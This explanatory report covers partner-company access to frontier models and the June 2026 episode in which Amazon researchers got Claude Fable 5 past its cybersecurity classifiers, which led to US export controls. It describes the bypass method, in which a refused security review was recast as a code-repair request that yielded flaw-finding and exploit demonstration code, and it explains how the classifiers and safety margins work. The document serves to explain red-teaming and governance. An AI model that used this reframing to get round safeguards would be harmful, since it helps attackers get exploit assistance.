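# Misuse of AI models by employees of partner companies: access, testing and reporting

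## Partner companies and their access to frontier models

When an employee of a company that partly owns an AI developer finds that the developer's newest model will help with hacking, the employee's company has to decide whom to tell. The developer can repair the model, the government can step in if the danger is serious, and other companies that use the model may want to know too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at Amazon got past the protections on Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and that the US government imposed controls that led Anthropic to take it offline. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. People still disagree about whether anyone involved misused anything. The answer depends in large part on how these companies are related and how their employees get access to the models.

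### How outsiders reach a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The models discussed here take written requests and produce text and program code, and they can work through long technical jobs with little supervision. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides who may use it. Anthropic and its main American rivals let outsiders send requests to their strongest models over the internet but do not give them copies, so the developer can refuse a single request or withdraw the whole service.

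Companies usually get access to frontier models in four ways. Anyone with an account can use a public app such as Claude.ai. A programming interface, or API, lets a company's own software send requests automatically. Cloud platforms, which rent out computing power, also sell access to models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude this way, and a business that already buys from one of them can add the model to its existing account. Finally, a developer may run a restricted programme for organisations it has checked, sometimes with a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot get.

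The access route can determine which protections apply to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong protections and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. An employee at one of those organisations could therefore get help from Mythos 5 that Fable 5's protections would have blocked, without having to trick the model.

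### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red-teaming

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic uses several at once because it expects each to fail sometimes. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests and reviews past use for patterns of abuse. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

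Some security requests are plainly harmless, and others are plainly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits (code or techniques that use software flaws to break into systems). Many fall in between, with no clear dividing line, and Anthropic puts the search for flaws in this ambiguous group. The company sets its classifiers to block ambiguous requests and also some that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers refuse some programmers with innocent questions, but someone who gets slightly past them usually gets help only with a request that is probably harmless.

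A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor one gets into the safety margin, or sometimes a little beyond it. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of them. As of June 30, 2026, the company knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. These are Anthropic's categories for its own product, and its staff have to judge where the margin ends and the danger begins, so an outside researcher may classify the same result differently.

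Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, and Herrera and Nolan found that many AI security experts agree. If some jailbreaks are inevitable, the developer's best hope is that well-intentioned people find the serious ones first. This is the purpose of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The permission matters because a red-teamer and a criminal may type exactly the same words.

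The difficulty would remain even without jailbreaks, because security work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. Suppose an engineer at a bank asks a model to list flaws in the program that handles customer logins. The engineer would use the list to make repairs, but a thief could use it to break in. The engineer may then ask for a short program showing that one of the flaws can let an intruder through, both to convince a busy colleague to fix it and to check afterwards that the fix works. That program is also the beginning of an attack. Neither request contains anything that shows whether an engineer or a thief wrote it.

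### Project Glasswing

When a developer can't judge a request on its own, it can try to judge the customer instead. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme giving vetted organisations access to its Mythos models for defensive security work. The company launched it on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it expected other models to have the same ability before long, possibly in less careful hands, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

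One example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line some five million times without detecting the flaw. The claims came from the company selling the model, but the software's maintainers had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement.

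Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at its launch. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, Apple, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Members were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, including by penetration testing, in which a defender attacks a system to test its security. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, and the company was adding about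 150 organisations. In October it moved the existing members into one tier of a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic asked partners to share information and best practices with each other as far as they were able. The announcement included a good deal of guidance on handling software flaws, but none on what a partner should do after finding a flaw in the safeguards of an Anthropic model. Private contracts may include such requirements.

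### Five kinds of partner

In this report, a partner is an outside company with a business tie to the developer and access to its models. Access varies with the type of tie. An outside tester may see a model weeks before the public does without owning any stock in the developer. Owning shares does not by itself give a company access. Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic revised them.

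The table shows the typical pattern for each kind of partner. Its last column lists incentives, which a company can always act against.

| Partner | Usual access | Why it has access | What it gains or loses if someone restricts the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investor | Often no more than any customer; a large investor may negotiate a licence for its own staff | It supplies money, and wants to use what it paid for | Its stake may lose value; if it also makes models, its own may sell better |
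| Cloud host | Runs the model in its data centres and resells it | The developer needs computing power and a route to business customers | It loses resale fees, unless customers switch to another model on the same platform |
| Vetted customer | A version with fewer safeguards, for an agreed purpose | It looks after software on which many people depend | It loses a tool for repairing its own systems; it gains some safety if attackers lose the tool as well |
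| Evaluator | Early access to the model, sometimes with its safeguards | The developer or a government wants an outside test | It may lose access to the thing it studies; its findings may gain weight |
| Contractor | Limited access for a paid task, such as writing test prompts or grading answers | The developer lacks the staff or the expertise | It loses work if the project stops, or gains work if repairs need more testing |

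### Amazon's roles at Anthropic

Real companies fit more than one row. Amazon fits at least four of the five in its relationship with Anthropic, and it is also a competitor.

Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. Fortune (2026) put the early instalments at around $8 billion, and Herrera and Nolan counted a total of at least $13 billion by June 2026. Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) that the total had reached about $18 billion when Anthropic went public in November. Citing the final prospectus, Lichtenberg put Amazon's holding at 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes, which are loans it can exchange for stock, and converting all of them would raise its share to 23.6%.

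Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, counted more than $750 billion in Anthropic's computing deals, with larger sums going to Google's chips and to SpaceX than to Amazon.

Amazon also sells Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, and keeps a fee on the sales. The marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon sells its own Nova models on Bedrock too, to many of the customers who might otherwise choose Claude. In a passage of its prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic wrote that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution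 partners, and competitors". It called the resulting conflicts of interest hard to foresee or mitigate.

In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Amazon's partnership with Anthropic amounted to a merger. Its decision, *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), lists a licence for Amazon to use Anthropic's models in its own services as one element of the deal. Amazon told the CMA that its developers and engineers would be able to use the models in their work and build products on them. Amazon Web Services is also a member of Glasswing, so an Amazon employee might have access to a Claude model under the licence, as a member of a vetted security team, or through an account on the public app. The terms and safeguards may differ between these routes.

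The evidence indicates that Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, contrary to some press reports. Anthropic said so during the British merger inquiry (PYMNTS, *UK’s CMA Launches Merger Inquiry Into Amazon Partnership With Anthropic*). When Anthropic named its seven directors in spring 2026, none represented Amazon. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (October 2026), common shareholders chose two directors and holders of voting preferred stock chose one. The other four seats, one of them vacant, belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Amazon's preferred stock was non-voting at the time.

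The stock sale did not change this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes on its cover a class of shares called Class N, which is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and carries no vote except where the law requires one. All of Amazon's shares are Class N. They generally become voting shares only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer gets the vote rather than Amazon. The trust elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

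A partner can have influence without votes. The CMA recorded that Amazon had secured rights to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. It thought such rights could, in principle, contribute to "material influence", the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises. Amazon has consistently denied having any such influence. The CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence, because Anthropic's British turnover was under £70 million and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together had a quarter of supply. For reporting misuse, the right to raise concerns may matter more than a board seat would have, because it gave Amazon, at least as of 2024, a formal and private way to bring bad news to Anthropic's management.

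### Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has much the same relationship with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It first invested in 2019 and held roughly 27% of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. It hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, resells them and builds them into its Copilot assistants. It also trains its own models.

Microsoft also has ties to Anthropic. It sells Claude through its Foundry platform and was among the first members of Project Glasswing. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), it also joined the chip and cloud companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock alongside the public offering. A Microsoft engineer who finds a weakness in Claude's safeguards therefore works for a company that is Anthropic's customer, reseller, shareholder and competitor, as well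 as a major shareholder in its chief rival.

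## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the shutdown of June 2026

Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than four days when Anthropic withdrew it under a US government order. Anthropic published two accounts, journalists obtained the government's letter, and an outside security expert read Amazon's research and described it. But nearly everything known about how the research reached the White House comes from reporters' anonymous sources, many of whom had taken a side.

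### From the release to the phone calls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, without finding a universal jailbreak.

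Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic notified the government of the date several times and the government did not object. A presidential order of June 2 asked companies to submit new models for review voluntarily but gave the government no official role in approving them, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

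That same week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but they didn't say on what date. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. Two people familiar with Amazon said that Jassy brought up the finding and that the officials suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because hackers using such a model could threaten the financial system.

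Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. By this account, Jassy described the Fable bypass but said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including other developers' models. The order that followed applied only to Anthropic.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report that gives a different account of how this began. Politico's unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. In the other account, Amazon volunteered the information during a conversation about something else.

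Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it did not name them. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders to raise concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

### The ultimatum and the letter

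The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday, June 12. People on Anthropic's side put the call at 1 p.m. Eastern in one account and 1:15 p.m. in another. They said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but would not say what it was. Anthropic asked for more information.

Anthropic and the government then held tense calls. According to Politico's reporting, which IAPP summarised, the participants included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The officials thought Amazon's findings were enough to prove a security problem, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei that keeping the model up was a bad decision.

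Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ended. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere. It did not explicitly order the company to switch anything off. News Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, quoted language from the letter that covered exports, re-exports, transfers within a foreign country and deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply.

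A deemed export is a transfer that US rules treat as an export even though nothing leaves the country. If a company in Seattle gives controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer in the same office, the rules treat the code as exported to Brazil. The rules are meant to stop foreign governments from obtaining sensitive technology through people who work or study in the United States.

The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Blocking connections from abroad would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company suspended both models for all users, including Americans, and left its older models running.

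According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The rule may not cover access to a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS has previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

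Commerce could reply that a model's answers are enough to leak the technology. In distillation, a rival trains its own system on a model's answers to a huge number of questions, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The argument is unlikely to succeed, according to the essay in Harvard Law Review. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though skilled people can, with great effort, reconstruct source code from them.

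The controls were also broader than the stated reason for them. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that finding some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

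It was unclear whether the restrictions covered permanent residents. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they covered foreigners with green cards, but the definition that Harvard Law Review cites exempts lawful residents. On June 23, a week before Commerce dropped the licence requirement, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive.

### What Amazon's researchers found

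The fullest public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic had shared the paper with her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request for a security review but answered a request framed as repair.

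The researchers could use Mythos, so they presumably had more access than an ordinary customer, perhaps through Amazon's membership of Project Glasswing. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic has said which account or agreement the researchers used.

Moussouris and Anthropic describe the most sensitive output a little differently. Moussouris wrote that the researchers took several manual steps to produce scripts to test the repairs. Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both may well be describing the same code, since a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

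Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and check the fix, and that no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Amazon's report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

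One reply, which Kahn (2026) set out in *‘Fix this code’*, is that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weak points. Moussouris would probably accept this, but she objects that attackers can get the same help elsewhere and that taking it away from defenders does more harm than good.

### Anthropic's tests on other models

Anthropic checked whether attackers could get the same help from other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could each identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, as described in Amazon's report.

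It also tried to reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and all eight models it tested could do so. They were five versions of Claude, from the small and cheap Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but some officials had reached a similar view within a day of the shutdown. According to an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, they told reporters that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities.

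The tests compared the models on the flaws in Amazon's report, many of which were already public. A weak model may do as well as a strong one on easy problems and much worse on hard ones, so the results can't show what Fable 5 would have done with more difficult code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported administration officials' opposing view that a workaround had opened Mythos's full hacking abilities. Neither side has published a test on harder targets.

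Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic before it published its results. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 80 people had signed by Sunday, June 14, and about 100 by the next day, including staff at Nvidia, Google and Adobe. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would hurt defenders while Chinese models kept improving. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of what security teams could already do with other models.

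### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. As a precaution, the classifiers block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. A technique can therefore bypass them and still give access only to requests within that margin. Anthropic called Amazon's result a borderline case in which the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

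However, Anthropic's own categories leave some doubt about this. Fable 5 found vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers, and Anthropic classes that kind of search as ambiguous rather than probably harmless. Its definition of a minor jailbreak is broad enough to include this result, but an official who considered any help with an ambiguous request a failure could call it serious. Anthropic, Amazon and others have since begun drafting a shared severity scale.

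Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Many users had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model less useful for defence. She was wrong about the first, at least for this technique, but the extra false alarms support the second.

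According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had informed Anthropic that its first changes weren't good enough. These accounts could both be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still fail against the one technique that officials want stopped.

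### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and the Commerce Department arranged to meet three of the company's technical staff the next day. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took on a larger role as the discussions became more technical and went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists.

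Members of Congress wanted to know what evidence the government had. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by June 26 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised concerns with the developer, whether officials had shared the facts behind those concerns, and whether they had tested other models by the same standard.

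On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to users Anthropic had vetted. On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Brown that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Lutnick also posted that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported. The June 2 order did not require companies to get such approval.

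Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1. Anthropic said it would restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. It was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration's case against Anthropic was largely about the company's attitude. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former administration AI czar who still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, gave the best-known version. He wrote on X on June 13 that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused."

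Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. The company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and Sacks thought it could hardly dismiss a way of gaining access to that weapon as minor. Unlike most people in the dispute, Sacks made these claims on the record, but was relaying what others had said in conversation.

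The two sides also disagree about several simpler facts:

| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When officials first asked Anthropic to act | An official told Axios that talks went on for hours early on Friday | A source said the first call came at 1 p.m., with a 90-minute deadline |
| Whether Amodei was available | An official told FOX Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat | A source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
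| Whether Anthropic rejected a repair | Sacks said publicly that Amodei refused | Sources said the company was happy to discuss the problem and never refused to fix it |
| Whether the release was reckless | An official told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and went ahead | The company said the government had explicitly approved the release |

Anthropic did not withdraw the models within 90 minutes. It could hardly have repaired them in that time, since the eventual fix took more than two weeks to develop and clear with the government. If officials described the threat as vaguely as Anthropic's sources say, it was reasonable for the company to ask for more information. But Anthropic also thought the finding was minor, and said so publicly that night. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that there was no real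 issue. Anthropic may have been willing to talk but still sounded dismissive to officials who wanted the model taken down first.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks said that dispute played no part in the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a connection harder to dismiss when he posted, the day after the shutdown, that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have removed Anthropic.

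In a more recent dispute over Mythos, officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the Fable release because Anthropic had given a foreign telecommunications company access to the model. They suspected the company of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the company when asked. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Philadelphia Inquirer article said NSA officials had no part in the June 12 decision. The agency may have argued for controls earlier and then played no part in the decision itself, but neither report explains the apparent discrepancy.

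Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, citing unnamed sources who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access. Nolan noted that the evidence was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

### What remains unknown

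Amazon has never publicly explained why its researchers tested Fable 5. They may have been checking a product it was about to sell to its own customers, doing security work under Glasswing, or answering a government request. In its only substantive statement, Amazon said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share details of such discussions. The statement is consistent with Politico's report that the government asked first, but doesn't confirm it. Amazon's reason for the testing matters in judging whether it was legitimate or a misuse of access.

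Amazon's financial interests don't suggest an obvious motive. The company stood to lose a great deal if Anthropic was harmed, but it also sells competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its Anthropic investments. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees joked that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others were sorry that they had never had a chance to use Fable 5.

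The date Amazon told Anthropic is also missing. Jassy called Bessent only two days after the release. If Amazon sent its findings on June 10, Anthropic had perhaps a day to respond before the government heard about them, and if it sent them on June 11, Anthropic may have had no time. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

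Even less is known about the other companies that called. FOX Business reported that five companies besides Amazon had found a workaround while testing Fable 5, which would make the problem look more serious, but GeekWire's summary includes Amazon among the "at least five". Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The callers may have made separate discoveries, or may have heard about Amazon's and called to express alarm.

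The government hasn't said what its own testing found before it acted. At a House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Jassy's reported warning. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, and he added that officials had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, and said the letter had not gone through an interagency review because the law did not require one.

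The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Commerce had reviewed and tested Fable 5 before its release and found no significant concerns, so it is unclear why the department imposed controls a day after Jassy's call. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but the official did not say whether it finished them before Lutnick sent the letter. Amazon, Anthropic and BIS did not respond to S&P Global's requests for comment on the hearing.

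## When use by a partner's employee is misuse

Amazon's reason for testing Fable 5 is unknown, so an outsider can't tell whether the test was a service to Anthropic or a breach of its rules. This is partly because people use the word "misuse" for both a contractor sharing a password and a criminal breaking into a bank.

In authorised testing, a person with legitimate access examines or attacks a system with its owner's agreement. In use outside the permitted purpose, the person also has legitimate access but uses it for a job it was not meant for. For example, a bank employee who has Mythos 5 to check the bank's programs goes outside that purpose by checking a cousin's website with it, even if the cousin welcomes the help. Unauthorised access means getting into a system, or into a closed part of one, without permission from anyone entitled to give it. Malicious use means using a model to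 cause harm or to help someone else cause it.

A single incident can fall under two of these headings. Someone who steals a password and then uses the model to rob a bank has committed both unauthorised access and malicious use. Either can also occur without the other. An employee with a valid account can use it maliciously, and a curious outsider can get in without permission and ask only for help with a website.

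### Four questions

Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did someone with the right to do so give this person access?
2. Did that permission cover the task?
3. Did the owner of the system under test agree?
4. What did the person do with the results?

Whether the owner of the system under test has agreed must be considered separately, because the system and the model usually belong to different companies. Anthropic can let an engineer use Claude, but it can't authorize the engineer to attack a hospital's computers. When the engineer is testing Claude's own safeguards, however, Anthropic both supplies the model and owns the system being tested.

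An employee can misuse the results of permitted work long after the work is over. For example, an engineer may find a flaw with everyone's permission and later sell it to a criminal.

### What a developer permits

The developer's usage policy sets most of the limits on what a user may do. Partners may also have private contracts, which can be stricter or looser. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that ConductAtlas dates to November 12, 2026, applies to everyone who sends requests to Claude, including customers who reach it through a cloud provider or reseller.

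Anthropic does not allow users to look for flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, unless they own or operate the system. It also allows work under a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report flaws, or a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may look for and report them. Both let an owner consent in advance to research by strangers.

Without prior authorisation from Anthropic, users may not intentionally bypass Claude's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, or train another AI model on its answers. They also may not resell access or pass it on through unauthorised means. None of these rules has an exception for good intentions. But Anthropic doesn't treat a blocked request as a violation in itself, so an employee who sets off a classifier by accident has not necessarily broken any rule.

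Limits on what a model may be used for can rule out legitimate work. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which absorbed the Glasswing members in October, approval normally covers an organisation's security work on its own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers the organisation's independent research under bug bounties or coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw first and publish only after an agreed time for repair. A security firm needs a second approval before its staff can use the model on work for clients. If an employee uses the model to test a client's network without that approval, the firm has broken the programme's terms and Anthropic can remove it from the programme, even though the client agreed to the test and its network may end up safer.

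### Six cases

The table applies the four questions to six imaginary cases, using Anthropic's current rules where a developer's rules matter.

| Case | Access? | Task permitted? | Owner agreed? | Results | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer scans the employer's own code | Yes | Yes | Yes, the employer owns it | The employer repairs the flaws | Authorised testing |
| The same engineer scans a supplier's product unasked and reports the flaw | Yes | Only if an exception applies | Only if the supplier has a bounty or disclosure policy that covers it | The supplier can make a repair | Authorised testing if the supplier invites such research; otherwise probably outside the purpose |
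| The engineer sells the flaw to an attacker | Yes | No | No | The buyer can attack the supplier's customers | Malicious use |
| An investor's researcher probes the safeguards of a publicly released model | Yes | Only with the developer's prior authorisation | The developer is the owner, so the same answer | A report to the developer, perhaps | Authorised testing with permission; outside the purpose without it |
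| A contractor lends a login to friends, who do harmless things | The contractor, yes; the friends, no | No | The developer did not agree to the friends' use | Nothing harmful | Unauthorised access by the friends; breach of terms by the contractor |
| A manager orders tests of a partner's model to help a rival product | Yes | Depends on the contract; training on the answers needs authorisation | Depends on the contract | A competitor benefits | Outside the purpose if the contract or policy excludes it |

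The supplier case depends largely on where the engineer does the scanning. Testing a copy of the product on the employer's own machines arguably falls under the exception for systems the user operates. That exception doesn't cover testing the supplier's live servers, which without an invitation may also be unauthorised access to the supplier's computers. Reporting the flaw afterwards counts in the engineer's favour but doesn't replace the supplier's consent.

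Whether selling a flaw is malicious depends on who buys it and what the buyer is likely to do with it. For example, an engineer may properly sell a flaw to the supplier if the supplier runs a bug bounty.

The lent login resembles a shared-login incident of April 2026. It matters even though nobody has been harmed, because the developer no longer knows who is using its model. The developer checked the contractor, or relied on the contractor's employer to do so, but it knows nothing about the friends. If one of them later does something dangerous, the developer's records will show it as the contractor's activity.

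In the rival-product case, the employee is following a manager's orders, but the manager can't expand the permission that the developer gave the company. Comparing models before buying is a normal reason to test one, and Anthropic's usage policy doesn't forbid it. Collecting thousands of the model's answers to train a competitor is misuse. The partner itself is responsible for it, so a company that looks only for disobedient employees will miss the problem.

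### Anthropic's four categories of cyber request

A developer has to apply these distinctions quickly, to requests from people it can't see. In July 2026, after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
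| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

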